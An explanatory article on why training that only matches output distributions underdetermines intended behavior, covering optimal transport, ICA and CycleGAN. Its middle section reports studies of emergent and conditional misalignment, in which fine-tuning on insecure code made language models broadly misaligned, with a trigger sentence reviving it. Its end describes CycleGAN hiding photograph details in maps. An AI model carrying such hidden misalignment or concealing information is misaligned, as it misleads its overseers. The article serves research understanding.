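# Underdetermination of intended behavior when training only matches output distributions

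## What does an output distribution tell a learner, and what does it leave out?

In machine learning, an output distribution is a tally of how often a system produces each possible output, with no record of the inputs that led to them. Some training methods only push a system to match an approved output distribution. A system can match that distribution perfectly while giving the wrong output for every input. This problem is called underdetermination, which means that several rules fit the evidence equally well, and the evidence alone cannot show which one the designers intended. The problem is greatest for systems that learn from two unmatched collections, such as a set of photographs and a separate set of sketches. It also matters when developers train language models to answer, refuse and keep a certain tone.

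### An assistant with three kinds of request

Suppose an assistant receives three kinds of request equally often: factual questions, requests for a poem, and dangerous requests, such as how to build a bomb. Its designers want it to answer the questions, write the poems and refuse the dangerous requests. They keep a log of approved outputs but delete the requests from it, so the log is one third answers, one third poems and one third refusals. A learner gets this log and a separate set of requests in no particular order.

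Some notation helps. P is the distribution of inputs, here one third for each kind of request, and Q is the distribution of approved outputs, here one third for each kind of response. A mapping T is a rule that gives each input an output. The intended mapping, T*, is the rule that gives each input the output its designers want for it. The pairing is the information about which output belongs to which input, and it is exactly what the designers deleted from the log. (A real request for a poem has many good responses. The example counts all poems as one output, so T* settles only the kind of response.)

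Now run T on inputs drawn from P and tally what comes out. That tally is the pushforward of P by T, written T#P. Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, a textbook on the mathematics of turning one distribution into another, defines it for every set B of outputs by

T#P(B) = P({x : T(x) ∈ B}).

The probability that an output lands in B is the total probability of the inputs that T sends there. A learner that matches output distributions looks for a T with T#P = Q. T#P contains only these totals, so nobody can tell from them which input contributed which part.

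Six one-to-one assignments of responses to types of request produce the approved mix. Factual questions can get any of the three responses, poem requests can get either of the remaining two, and dangerous requests get the last one, which makes 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 assignments.

| Factual question | Poem request | Dangerous request | Kinds handled as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| answer | poem | refusal | 3 |
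| answer | refusal | poem | 1 |
| poem | answer | refusal | 1 |
| refusal | poem | answer | 1 |
| poem | refusal | answer | 0 |
| refusal | answer | poem | 0 |

Only the top row is T*. An auditor who looked at the mix of outputs would find that each response makes up one third of the outputs in every row, including the fourth, where the assistant refuses to name the capital of France and explains how to build the bomb.

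With n equally common inputs and n distinct outputs, the same argument gives n! assignments, which is 3,628,800 for ten inputs. Peyré proves that these are the only deterministic solutions in this setting, since every mapping that turns one collection into the other is a permutation (a one-to-one reshuffling). A learner that picked a permutation at random would give each input its intended output with probability 1/n, so on average it would get one input right, however large n is.

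Repeated outputs reduce the number of mappings that fit the log, but many still remain. Suppose the heap holds six requests, two of each kind, and the log holds two answers, two poems and two refusals. Then 6!/(2! × 2! × 2!) = 90 mappings fit, and most of them treat two requests of the same kind differently, such as by answering one factual question and refusing the other. Equal shares keep the arithmetic simple, but many mappings share one output distribution under far weaker conditions too.

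### Random behavior and the meaning of "identifiable"

The six rows assume that the assistant always treats a given kind of request the same way, but it might also act at random. A coupling, which is a joint distribution of inputs and outputs whose marginal distributions are P and Q, covers both cases. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a map sends everything at one point to a single destination, whereas a coupling can split it among several. Such splitting is necessary when there is only one input and the approved outputs are half y₁ and half y₂, because no deterministic rule can produce that mix.

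For the assistant, a coupling is a three-by-three table of probabilities in which every row and every column adds up to one third. These totals leave four of the nine entries free, so the behaviors consistent with P and Q form a four-dimensional space with the six assignments at its corners. The assistant at the center of this space ignores the request and picks a response uniformly at random. It matches Q exactly but gives the right response only a third of the time.

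Training can single out the intended mapping only if that mapping is identifiable, meaning that unlimited data and the assumptions would together determine it uniquely. In *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026) say that a training criterion identifies the intended mapping if every mapping that is optimal under it agrees with the intended one on all inputs, except possibly a set of probability zero. Matching T#P to Q fails this test in the example because six different rules are optimal.

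Identifiability is a property of the training criterion, and Shrestha and Fu (2024) stress in *Towards Identifiable Unsupervised Domain Translation* that it has nothing to do with the optimization procedure. More computing power, a bigger network or a longer log of outputs may bring a learner closer to some solution of T#P = Q, but none of them makes the intended solution score better than the other five.

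### Three levels of evidence

Outputs alone are the weakest evidence, and they leave all six rows standing.

Input-output pairs on the training inputs are much stronger evidence. One example of a dangerous request with its refusal cuts the six rows to two, provided that the assistant treats each kind of request uniformly and still has to match the mix. A second example, such as a factual question with its answer, leaves only T*. With n inputs, k such examples, each for a different input, leave (n − k)! permutations. One example with ten inputs leaves 362,880, so a few pairs can still leave many permutations unless some further assumption ties the inputs to one another.

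Even a complete set of training pairs does not determine behavior on inputs never seen in training. Peyré notes that a mapping that matches the two collections may take arbitrary values away from the training inputs. The definition of identifiability has the same limit, because it covers only inputs that P produces. If P contains no dangerous requests written in Welsh, two assistants can agree on everything in P and differ on every dangerous request in Welsh. Behavior on these unseen inputs depends on the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

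That bias is often helpful. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes a test of instruction fine-tuning, which trains a language model on instructions paired with responses. Researchers withheld one type of task, such as translation, from training and then tested the model on it. Training on the other tasks improved performance on the withheld one. Small models did not improve, possibly because the training tasks used all their capacity.

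Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly on unrelated topics, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) examines models whose training requests gave an educational excuse for the insecure code. These models wrote insecure code about as often as models trained without the excuse, but they did not become broadly misaligned under the default system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation). Changing the requests paired with the insecure code therefore changed how the models behaved on requests unrelated to code. Some of the misalignment came back when the experimenters added the sentence "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", which had no such effect on the original model.

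*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a similar result for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The experimenters trained it on insecure code under a system prompt that called it a malicious, evil assistant, hoping to tie the bad behavior to that prompt. The model still showed misalignment under several non-malicious system prompts, while the original model and a model trained on secure code did not. Every training example paired the malicious prompt with behavior that fit it, but the examples did not determine what the model would do in other contexts.

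### Which training signals carry the pairing

A training signal carries only output information when its value depends on the mapping T only through the pushforward T#P. The loss then has the form L(T) = F(T#P) for some function F, so two mappings with the same pushforward get the same loss. Combining several signals of this form does not distinguish them either. For example, a target for the refusal rate, a target for average length and a check on tone all depend only on the output distribution, and all six rows of the table pass all three.

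| Signal | What it measures | Does it carry the pairing? |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator that receives outputs alone | whether outputs resemble the approved ones | no |
| Target refusal rate | the share of refusals | no |
| Target tone | the style of responses, taken by themselves | no |
| Score that ignores the prompt | the quality of a response in isolation | no |
| Supervised fine-tuning | the probability of the approved response given its prompt | yes |
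| Comparisons that include the prompt | which of two responses suits this prompt better | yes |

The discriminator is a second network that learns to tell approved outputs from generated ones, while the system learns to produce outputs that the discriminator classifies as approved. Shrestha and Fu write the loss for the common version as the average of log d(y) over approved outputs y, plus the average of log(1 − d(T(x))) over inputs x, where d is the discriminator's estimate that an output is an approved one. The input x appears only inside T(x), so the discriminator never receives x alongside the output and cannot detect that a good sketch of a bridge is a bad sketch of this particular photograph. This is the standard arrangement in unpaired translation, where a system learns to convert items of one kind into another without matched examples. If the discriminator received photograph and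 sketch together, and its approved examples included genuine pairs, the loss would also reflect whether each sketch matched its photograph.

Supervised fine-tuning differs only in conditioning each response on an instruction. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, describe ordinary instruction tuning as minimizing −log p(response | instruction), averaged over the training examples. If the instruction is replaced with an empty string, the model can directly learn only p(y), how common each response y is, not p(y | x), how likely that response is given the instruction x.

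### Where language models get the pairing

Standard language-model training does pair prompts with responses. The original work on instruction fine-tuning drew on 62 datasets, with up to 30,000 examples from each. *Deep Learning for Physicists* puts the total at around a million instruction-response pairs. Preference training, which uses human judgments of which response is better, normally stores each judgment as a prompt with a chosen and a rejected response. A modern assistant is therefore not the product of output matching alone. The practical question is when the pairing of prompts and responses is absent, when it is present but unused, and when nobody can check it.

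Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned two language models on about a thousand good responses with the instructions removed. An automatic judge compared their answers with those of models trained on both instructions and responses, where a 50% win rate would mean equal quality. Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of comparisons after response-only training and 2.4% before any fine-tuning. OLMo-7B won 43.7% after and 4.7% before.

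The models had already learned most of the pairing between requests and responses in pretraining, which explains the apparent contradiction with the three-request example. Hewitt and colleagues tested how often the original Llama model gave the true response to an instruction a higher probability than a good response to some other instruction. It did so 80.4% of the time, slightly more often than the instruction-tuned model at 77.4%. Pretraining text is full of questions followed by their answers, so a model that learns to predict the next word also learns which answers tend to follow which questions. Fine-tuning on responses made good responses more probable in general, and the model matched them to requests using what it had learned in pretraining.

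An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, came closer still to the example. They mixed 500 refusals into 1,000 ordinary responses, so that a third of the log was refusals, and trained models on it without any requests. Then they measured how often the models refused unsafe requests from four test sets. With responses drawn from the Alpaca dataset, the average refusal rates were these:

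| Model | Responses only, no refusals added | Responses only, 500 refusals | Full pairs, 500 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

A model that ignored its input and copied the log's proportions would refuse about a third of all requests. These models did better. Gemma-2-2B, for example, refused 45% of unsafe requests but only 14% of harmless ones worded to look unsafe. Still, An and colleagues found that only one of the four models here nearly matched the results of paired training. The gap also varied by dataset. With responses from another collection, LIMA, Llama-3.1-8B refused slightly more often without the pairs (0.85) than with them (0.77). How much of the pairing a model brings from pretraining should be measured case by case.

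The log also retained some information about the requests, because the refusals in this experiment included reasons. One was a refusal to help with "violent or harmful actions towards animals", which comes close to identifying the request. A bare "I can't help with that" would carry much less information.

Paired training still did better on finer details. On a test that breaks instructions into separate requirements, An and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B met 77% of them after paired training and 69% after response-only training. In one case, the response-only model wrote a good list of exam questions but put keywords before each question, separated by commas, when the instruction asked for them after each question, separated by semicolons.

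Supplying prompts paired with responses does not guarantee that training uses the pairing. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that a reward model, which learns from human comparisons to score responses, can lower its training loss by judging the responses while ignoring the prompts. It can also be hard to check whether a response fits its prompt. Anyone can see that a refusal is the wrong response to a question about the capital of France, but when a translation is from a language that no available person reads, a reviewer can judge whether the English is fluent but not whether it correctly translates the sentence.

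## Why do many mappings give the same output distribution?

The six rules for the three-request assistant differ only in how they rearrange the kinds of request. If someone swaps the poem requests with the dangerous requests before giving them to T*, the assistant refuses the poem requests and responds to the dangerous ones in verse. Each kind still makes up one third of the requests, so the mix of outputs stays the same. The argument extends to any distribution of inputs, including photographs and sentences, and accounts for every invertible mapping that matches the approved outputs.

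### Reshuffling the inputs

A measure-preserving automorphism (MPA) of P is a one-to-one reshuffling m of the inputs that leaves their distribution unchanged, so that m#P = P. Every distribution has a trivial MPA, the identity, which moves nothing. Suppose m is some other MPA, and let T′(x) = T*(m(x)), which means reshuffling first and applying the intended mapping second. T′ sends P to Q, by the following steps for any set B of outputs:

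1. T′#P(B) is the probability that T*(m(x)) lands in B.
2. Let A be the set of inputs whose intended output lies in B. Then T*(m(x)) lands in B exactly when m(x) lands in A, so the probability in step 1 equals m#P(A).
3. Since m preserves P, m#P(A) = P(A).
4. Since T* sends P to Q, P(A) = Q(B).

The first three steps hold for any mapping T, even a poor one, so T(x) and T(m(x)) always have the same pushforward. A loss that depends only on the pushforward therefore has the same value for both throughout training, not only when the match is perfect.

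If T* is one-to-one, T′ gives the wrong output to every input that m moves. Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, proved this for CycleGAN, a widely used system for unpaired translation. CycleGAN also trains a second network to translate back, and penalizes round trips that do not return to the starting point (cycle consistency). T′ avoids this penalty because it also has an exact inverse. If T* gives several inputs the same output, some reshufflings are harmless. For example, swapping two factual questions changes nothing when the assistant should simply answer both.

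### Every invertible solution comes from a reshuffling

Conversely, if T* is invertible, then every invertible mapping T that sends P to Q is the intended mapping T* applied after an MPA. To see this, let S be the inverse of T* and define m(x) = S(T(x)), so m takes x to the input whose intended output is T(x). T sends P to Q and S sends Q back to P, so m preserves P. Applying T* to m(x) undoes S and gives T(x), as required. Only one m does this for a given T.

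Moriakov and colleagues point out that the invertible solutions therefore correspond one to one with the MPAs. Nothing in this set of solutions distinguishes T* from the others, because applying every MPA to a wrong solution gives the same set.

Reshuffling the outputs gives no solutions beyond those found by reshuffling the inputs. Shrestha and Fu apply a measure-preserving automorphism (MPA) h of the output distribution after the translation T*, which gives h(T*(x)). This equals T*(m(x)), where m(x) = S(h(T*(x))) and S is the inverse of T*, and m is an MPA of the input distribution P.

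Counting MPAs can understate the ambiguity when the intended mapping is not invertible. Suppose half of all requests are harmless, a quarter concern weapons and a quarter poisons, and the designers want the assistant to answer the harmless half and refuse the rest. If each kind counts as a single input, the only non-trivial MPA swaps weapons with poisons, which leaves the intended behavior unchanged because the assistant should refuse both. But an assistant that refuses every harmless request and answers every dangerous one also produces half answers and half refusals.

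### Mirrors and rotations

The simplest continuous case is a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. Suppose a learner must learn to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit from two unpaired sets of readings. The Celsius readings are Gaussian with mean μ = 20 and standard deviation 5. The intended mapping is T*(x) = 1.8x + 32, so the Fahrenheit readings are Gaussian with mean 68 and standard deviation 9.

Values equally far above and below the mean of a bell curve are equally common, so the mirror map m(x) = 2μ − x is an MPA. Here μ = 20, so m(x) = 40 − x and the spurious mapping is T*(40 − x) = 104 − 1.8x.

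| Celsius reading | Intended output | Mirrored output |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 86 |
| 15 | 59 | 77 |
| 20 | 68 | 68 |
| 25 | 77 | 59 |
| 30 | 86 | 50 |

Over all readings, both rules produce a Gaussian with mean 68 and standard deviation 9. But the mirrored rule is wrong by about 14 degrees on average, and it assigns the coldest temperature to the hottest day.

For any continuous distribution on a line, even an asymmetric one, sending each value to the one at the opposite percentile leaves the distribution unchanged. This map is m(x) = F⁻¹(1 − F(x)), where F(x) is the fraction of inputs at or below x. For example, if waiting times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one hour, the map exchanges a wait of 138 minutes (the 90th percentile) with one of about 6 minutes (the 10th).

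Shrestha and colleagues prove that a continuous one-dimensional distribution has at most one differentiable MPA besides the identity, which is this mirror. Their proof converts the values to percentiles, which are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A differentiable map that keeps them evenly spread cannot stretch or compress any part of that interval, so its slope must be 1, which gives the identity, or −1, which gives the mirror. Without the differentiability condition, there are infinitely many MPAs, because swapping any two separate percentile bands of equal width, such as the 10th to 20th and the 70th to 80th, also preserves the distribution.

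With two or more features, even smooth MPAs form a continuum. The density of a standard Gaussian, whose coordinates are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, depends only on the distance from the center. Rotations don't change that distance, so every rotation is an MPA. A rotation in n dimensions has n(n − 1)/2 free parameters, or one parameter for two features and 4,950 for a hundred.

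Other distributions inherit these rotations through a three-step construction:

1. Transform the inputs with an invertible map G that turns P into a standard Gaussian.
2. Apply a rotation R.
3. Transform back with G⁻¹.

The result, m = G⁻¹∘R∘G, preserves P because G maps P to the Gaussian, the rotation R leaves the Gaussian unchanged, and G⁻¹ maps it back to P. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) calls this the "rotated-Gaussian" MPA and writes it out for independent features, where G converts each feature to its percentile and then to the Gaussian value at that percentile.

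For example, suppose brightness and contrast vary independently in a set of photographs, and one photograph is at the 90th percentile for brightness and the 50th for contrast. Its Gaussian coordinates are (1.28, 0). A rotation by 45 degrees moves it to (0.91, 0.91), about the 82nd percentile for both. The rotation leaves the set's distribution of brightness and contrast unchanged, but it gives this photograph the values that another one had.

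When features are dependent, the Darmois construction can turn their continuous distribution into a uniform one on a cube. It replaces the first feature with its percentile, the second with its percentile among inputs that share the same first value, and so on. Shrestha and Fu use it to prove that a non-trivial continuous MPA exists whenever P has a continuous, positive density on a simply connected region, meaning a region in one piece where any loop can shrink to a point. They map the inputs to the cube, reflect the cube through its center and map back.

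Moriakov and colleagues show that such reshufflings exist under even weaker conditions. P only needs to have some continuous part, or two individual inputs with the same probability. The resulting reshufflings may be so irregular that no neural network would learn them. To get smooth ones, they assume that a smooth invertible model can generate the data from Gaussian noise, and they cite the success of Glow, an image generator of this type, as evidence that natural images meet this assumption. The theorem is solid, but its application to real images depends on that judgment.

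### Why more unpaired samples do not help

A larger sample of unmatched inputs and outputs provides no evidence against the mirrored rule, because that rule fits the exact distributions P and Q. More data only improves the estimates of P and Q. With a million Celsius readings, for example, the standard error of their mean is 0.005 degrees. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2023), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, describe ambiguities of this type as "unresolvable even with an infinite amount of data".

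Xu and Kanan (2026), in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, tested a related problem in which the learner has more information. Two observers judge how different the same colors look, but the labels identifying the colors are missing. The learner searches for the matching that makes the two sets of pairwise differences agree. With nine hues, there are 362,880 possible matchings. If the hues are evenly spaced around a perfectly symmetric color wheel, the differences narrow these to nine rotations and nine reflections, but cannot distinguish among those 18.

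When Xu and Kanan raised the number of search attempts from 5 to 320, the average distance between a color's recovered and true positions on the symmetric wheel fell only from 0.638 to 0.623. With nine irregularly placed points, the search found the right matching at every number of attempts. Increasing the number of hues around the same circle from 6 to 72 did not remove the ambiguity, but varying saturation and brightness did.

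They then compared 93 representations of colors from inside 12 vision models. A mismatch counted as catastrophic if at least half the colors ended up far from their true place. Replacing the nine regular hues with nine colors chosen to avoid symmetry cut the rate of catastrophic mismatches from 75% to 2%.

More search did help with real human judgments of the nine hues, raising exact recovery from 62% to 100%. People do not perceive the color wheel as perfectly symmetric, so there was a single best matching, and the difficulty was finding it. Matching P to Q does not use differences between inputs, so it cannot benefit from these irregularities.

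### Unequal frequencies and random behavior

Unequal frequencies can remove the ambiguity among deterministic rules. Suppose that 50% of requests are factual questions, 30% ask for poems and 20% are dangerous, and the log contains 50% answers, 30% poems and 20% refusals. If the assistant gives every request of one kind the same kind of response, the poems must all go to the poem requests and the refusals to the dangerous requests, which leaves the answers for the factual questions. T* is therefore the only deterministic solution.

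More unpaired data can help here. With shares of 35%, 33% and 32%, swapping poems and refusals changes the log by only one percentage point. In a log of 1,000 outputs, each share has a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is too large to detect the swap. With 100,000 outputs, the standard error falls to about 0.15 points, which is small enough if the request shares are known as precisely.

The mapping is ambiguous again if rules can be random. The coupling table for the 50/30/20 case still has four free entries, so infinitely many random rules match the log. Two of them appear below, next to the intended rule.

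| Request | Intended | Ignores the request | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question (50%) | answer | 50% answer, 30% poem, 20% refusal | 60% poem, 40% refusal |
| Poem request (30%) | poem | 50% answer, 30% poem, 20% refusal | answer |
| Dangerous request (20%) | refusal | 50% answer, 30% poem, 20% refusal | answer |
| Requests handled as intended | 100% | 38% | 0% |

The assistant that ignores the request is right with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. This is slightly higher than in the equal-share case because its most common response is the right one for the most common request. The assistant in the last column randomizes only on factual questions and is never right. It complies with every dangerous request, but its outputs are still 50% answers, 30% poems and 20% refusals. Any weighted mixture of these three rules also matches the log.

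Language models usually sample their responses, so this randomness is normal. One can also write a random rule as a deterministic rule that takes a random number u between 0 and 1 as an extra input. For example, the assistant that is always wrong answers a factual question with a poem when u is below 0.6 and with a refusal otherwise. Because u is continuous, the pair of request and u meets the condition of Moriakov and colleagues for having non-trivial MPAs, although the three kinds of request alone have none.

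Even without randomness, the solution is unique only if each kind of request is treated as a single input, and real users phrase their requests in many ways. If the 50/30/20 mix consists of 100 different, equally common requests (50 questions, 30 poem requests and 20 dangerous requests), the number of deterministic rules that match the log is 100!/(50! × 30! × 20!), or about 4.8 × 10⁴². One of them gives poems to 30 of the questions, refuses the other 20 and answers everything else, so it is wrong on every request. The log does not contain the rule that all dangerous requests should get the same treatment, so that rule has to come from the learner's inductive bias or some other source.

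### Which reshufflings survive a restricted model

Xi and Bloem-Reddy explain in general how such restrictions reduce the ambiguity. They study generative models in which an invertible function f, the generator, turns hidden values z with distribution P_z into the observed data. If two generators f₁ and f₂ fit the data equally well, the transformation f₂⁻¹∘f₁ maps the hidden value that f₁ assigns to an observation to the one that f₂ assigns to it. This is the same construction as m(x) = S(T(x)) above, where the generator corresponds to the mapping and the hidden values to the inputs.

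Their main theorem states that the remaining ambiguity is exactly the overlap of two sets. The first contains every transformation f₂⁻¹∘f₁ that a pair of allowed generators can form, and the second contains every transformation that turns one allowed hidden distribution into another. When the hidden distribution is fixed in advance, the second set consists of its MPAs. Restricting the functions, the distributions or both therefore reduces the ambiguity only if it removes transformations from the overlap. Allowing only straight-line formulas does not help in the temperature example, because the mirror map is also a straight line.

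Grover, Chute and colleagues (2020), in *AlignFlow*, found that different mappings can fit the data equally well in their own system, which translates between two image collections through a shared hidden space. The distribution in that space is a standard Gaussian, which does not change when its coordinates are reordered. If the networks are flexible enough to represent the reordering, a second translation fits both collections with exactly the same likelihood. Every mapping in AlignFlow is invertible by design, so invertibility alone does not make the translation unique.

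Some uses of a model don't require a unique solution. Xi and Bloem-Reddy call a task identifiable if all equally good fits give the same result on it. If two laboratories fit the same temperature data, and one finds the intended rule while the other finds its mirror image, they will agree on the average Fahrenheit temperature and the share of days above 80 degrees, but they will disagree on today's temperature.

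### The same problem in the search for hidden causes

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a method for recovering hidden causes from mixtures of them. The standard example is a cocktail party where several people talk at once and several microphones each record a blend of the voices. The learner is given neither the separate voices nor how the room mixes them. ICA assumes that the voices are statistically independent and searches for an unmixing that turns the recordings into independent signals.

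If the mixing is linear, this works up to the order and scale of the voices, provided that at most one of them has a Gaussian distribution. It fails with more than one because of the rotations described above. If s₁ and s₂ are independent standard Gaussians, then (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2 are also independent standard Gaussians, so a learner could return two equal blends of the speakers and pass every test of independence. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) explains that linear ICA excludes Gaussians because other distributions can't be linearly mixed in this way and stay independent. With two uniform sources, for instance, the sum can reach its maximum only when the difference is zero, so the blends are dependent.

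Nonlinear mixing removes this protection. The rotated-Gaussian construction then works for sources with any smooth distribution, and Gresele and colleagues show that the resulting signals are independent but still mixed. The Darmois construction is more troubling because it turns the recordings into independent signals even if the original sources were not independent. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) points out that once a learner has one solution with signals spread uniformly over a cube, every measure-preserving automorphism (MPA) of the cube produces another, so there are infinitely many solutions.

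One objection is that these false solutions are contrived. Gresele and colleagues argue that a rotated-Gaussian solution depends on the distribution of the sources, whereas the acoustics of a real room do not depend on what people are saying. That is a reasonable ground for preferring some solutions, but it is hard to turn into a test. Any solution whose recovered sources are uniform satisfies an existing criterion for this kind of independence, and the Darmois construction always produces uniform sources. The same objection applies to the mirrored temperature rule, because the constant in 104 − 1.8x depends on the average reading, but the formula is no more complicated than the right one.

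Researchers usually restore identifiability in nonlinear ICA by observing an extra variable, such as the time segment or experimental condition of each recording. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) notes that if the distribution of the sources varies enough with this variable, the learner can recover the sources up to their order and a separate invertible, possibly nonlinear, transformation of each one.

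Unpaired translation has one advantage over ICA, because the learner has samples of the inputs and does not have to guess their distribution. Xi and Bloem-Reddy draw the same contrast within linear models. Factor analysis has no ambiguity of scale because it fixes the hidden distribution as a standard Gaussian, whereas ICA has one because it leaves the distribution open. Even with the distribution fixed, factor analysis cannot rule out any rotation, just as a translator that knows P cannot rule out any MPA.

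## Why do translators trained without pairs sometimes preserve meaning and sometimes not?

In 2017 a group at Berkeley trained a system on two unmatched collections of images, and it learned to turn horses into zebras and summer views of Yosemite into winter ones. By the argument above, a system that turned each horse into a zebra from some other picture could have matched the zebra collection just as well. The Berkeley system mostly avoided such errors, but closely related systems made them. Evidence suggests that the difference comes less from the training objective than from the networks' design and initial weights.

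### The cycle loss and the hope behind it

*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced this system, CycleGAN. One network, T, translates inputs into outputs, and another, U, translates outputs back. Each network trains against its own discriminator, and the resulting adversarial loss pushes T#P toward Q and U#Q toward P. Zhu and colleagues recognized that this loss could not determine which output should be paired with each input.

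They therefore added the cycle loss,

L_cyc(T, U) = E_P‖U(T(x)) − x‖₁ + E_Q‖T(U(y)) − y‖₁.

E_P averages over inputs, E_Q averages over approved outputs, and ‖·‖₁ sums the absolute pixel differences between two images. The first term is large when translating inputs to the other collection and back changes them, and the second measures the same thing for outputs. Zhu and colleagues compared this to translating a sentence from English to French and back, which should return the original sentence. In training, they gave the cycle loss ten times the weight of each adversarial loss.

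They hoped T would have to preserve an image's content so that U could restore the image. If T turned every horse into the same zebra, U could not determine which horse to restore. T would therefore have to carry over information about the horse's pose and surroundings, and the obvious way is to give the zebra the same ones. The formula does force T to carry over this information, but T does not have to do it that way.

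### What the cycle loss leaves open

Any invertible mapping T that sends P to Q has zero cycle loss when U is its inverse, even if T is wrong, because the loss does not compare T(x) with the intended output T*(x). The mirrored temperature rule, for example, turns 10 degrees Celsius into 86 degrees Fahrenheit, and its inverse, (104 − y)/1.8, turns 86 back into 10.

The cycle loss excludes rules that lose information, such as the assistant that picks its response at random. If each kind of request counts as a single input, only the six one-to-one assignments remain when the three kinds are equally common, and only T* remains when their shares are 50%, 30% and 20%. The cycle loss helps less with richer inputs, because every measure-preserving automorphism (MPA) of the inputs still gives a solution.

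AlignFlow, the translator that is invertible by design, always recovers its inputs perfectly, so its cycle loss is exactly zero whatever it learns. Grover and colleagues trained versions of it on aerial photographs and maps with different mixtures of adversarial training and maximum likelihood, which makes the observed images as probable as possible under the model. Some versions translated much less accurately than others, with mean squared error on test images ranging from 0.021 to 0.056 in one direction of translation.

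Zhu and colleagues also removed parts of CycleGAN's loss to see what each part contributed. One task was to turn street photographs into label maps, which assign each pixel a class such as road, tree or building. The last column of the table shows how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones, averaged over the classes.

| Training | Pixels labeled correctly | Class overlap |
|---|---|---|
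| Cycle loss alone | 10% | 0.02 |
| Adversarial loss alone | 53% | 0.07 |
| CycleGAN (both) | 58% | 0.16 |
| pix2pix, trained on true pairs | 85% | 0.32 |

The version trained with only the adversarial loss produced the same label map for every photograph, yet it labeled 53% of pixels correctly, presumably because most street scenes have a road at the bottom and buildings at the sides. A translator can therefore score well on average without using its input. Adding the cycle loss fixed this collapse and more than doubled the class overlap, but paired training still did much better.

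Some of that gap came from errors that the cycle loss cannot detect. CycleGAN sometimes swapped the labels for trees and buildings, which U can undo by swapping them back. It also often turned Monet's daytime paintings into photographs taken at sunset. Zhu and colleagues reduced such color changes with an identity loss, which penalizes the network that produces photographs for altering an image that is already a photograph. They suggested that resolving the swapped labels might require weak supervision about meaning.

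### Digits that became other digits

Moriakov and colleagues tested whether a network would learn a wrong reshuffling by training CycleGAN to translate handwritten digits into handwritten digits. At each step they drew two random batches from MNIST and treated one as inputs and the other as approved outputs. The natural solution is to leave each image unchanged. They then used a separate classifier to check whether each translation showed the same digit as its input.

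The network tended toward a fixed permutation of the ten digits, with short cycles such as turning 2s into 6s and 6s into 2s, rather than leaving images unchanged or assigning digits at random. Moriakov and colleagues suggest that the network may have represented which digit an image shows separately from the handwriting style. If so, it could change the digit and keep the style, and any permutation of the digits would roughly preserve the distribution, since the ten digits are about equally common.

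Real networks never reach a loss of exactly zero, so Moriakov and colleagues also bounded what a reshuffling m can do to an approximate solution:

L(T∘m, m⁻¹∘U) ≤ max(C, 1) · L(T, U) + 2α · E_P‖m(x) − x‖.

L is the total loss, C is the most that m⁻¹ can stretch the distance between two images, and α is the weight of an identity loss, which is the distance between an image and its translation. Without the identity loss, α is zero, and a reshuffling that doesn't stretch distances cannot increase the total loss. With it, the possible increase depends on how far m moves the images. The identity loss gives only weak protection against reshuffling when the two collections look very different, because a good translation then has to change the images a lot, so the developer has to keep α small.

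They checked this on brain scans, translating between T1 and FLAIR, two MRI settings that show the same tissue with different contrast. A left-right flip should be close to an MPA because brains are nearly symmetric. They trained four models and measured loss and accuracy before and after flipping the outputs. Accuracy is in decibels, where higher is better, and the table shows the T1-to-FLAIR direction.

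| Weight of identity loss | Loss | Loss after flip | Accuracy | Accuracy after flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 23.8 | 15.4 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 2.31 | 24.6 | 15.5 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 4.62 | 24.0 | 15.2 |
| 40 | 3.36 | 11.27 | 24.6 | 16.0 |

Without the identity loss, flipping the outputs raised the loss by only about a fifth, although it made the mean squared error about seven times larger. With the identity loss, flipping raised the loss much more, but the unflipped outputs were barely more accurate. The model trained without the identity loss had already learned the right orientation, even though its loss only weakly favored it.

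Network design may explain why the scans kept their orientation while the digits changed. The scan translators had skip connections, which pass the layout of the input directly to later layers. The digit translator had none between its two halves, and it squeezed every image through a narrow middle layer. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation, but Moriakov and colleagues also suspect that architecture has a major influence. They advise against using CycleGAN to translate between very different kinds of images in critical tasks such as medical imaging.

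### A photograph hidden in a map

A one-to-one translation is impossible when one collection contains more detail than the other. A street map does not show roof colors or tree positions, so many aerial photographs share one correct map. The cycle loss still requires U to restore the exact photograph.

In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps and found that it met this requirement. In one case, a white roof with black dots became plain gray on the generated map, but the dots reappeared when U turned the map back into a photograph. When Chu and colleagues increased the map's local contrast, they found faint, fine-grained variation in areas that looked empty. T had learned to encode the photograph in this variation, and U to decode it.

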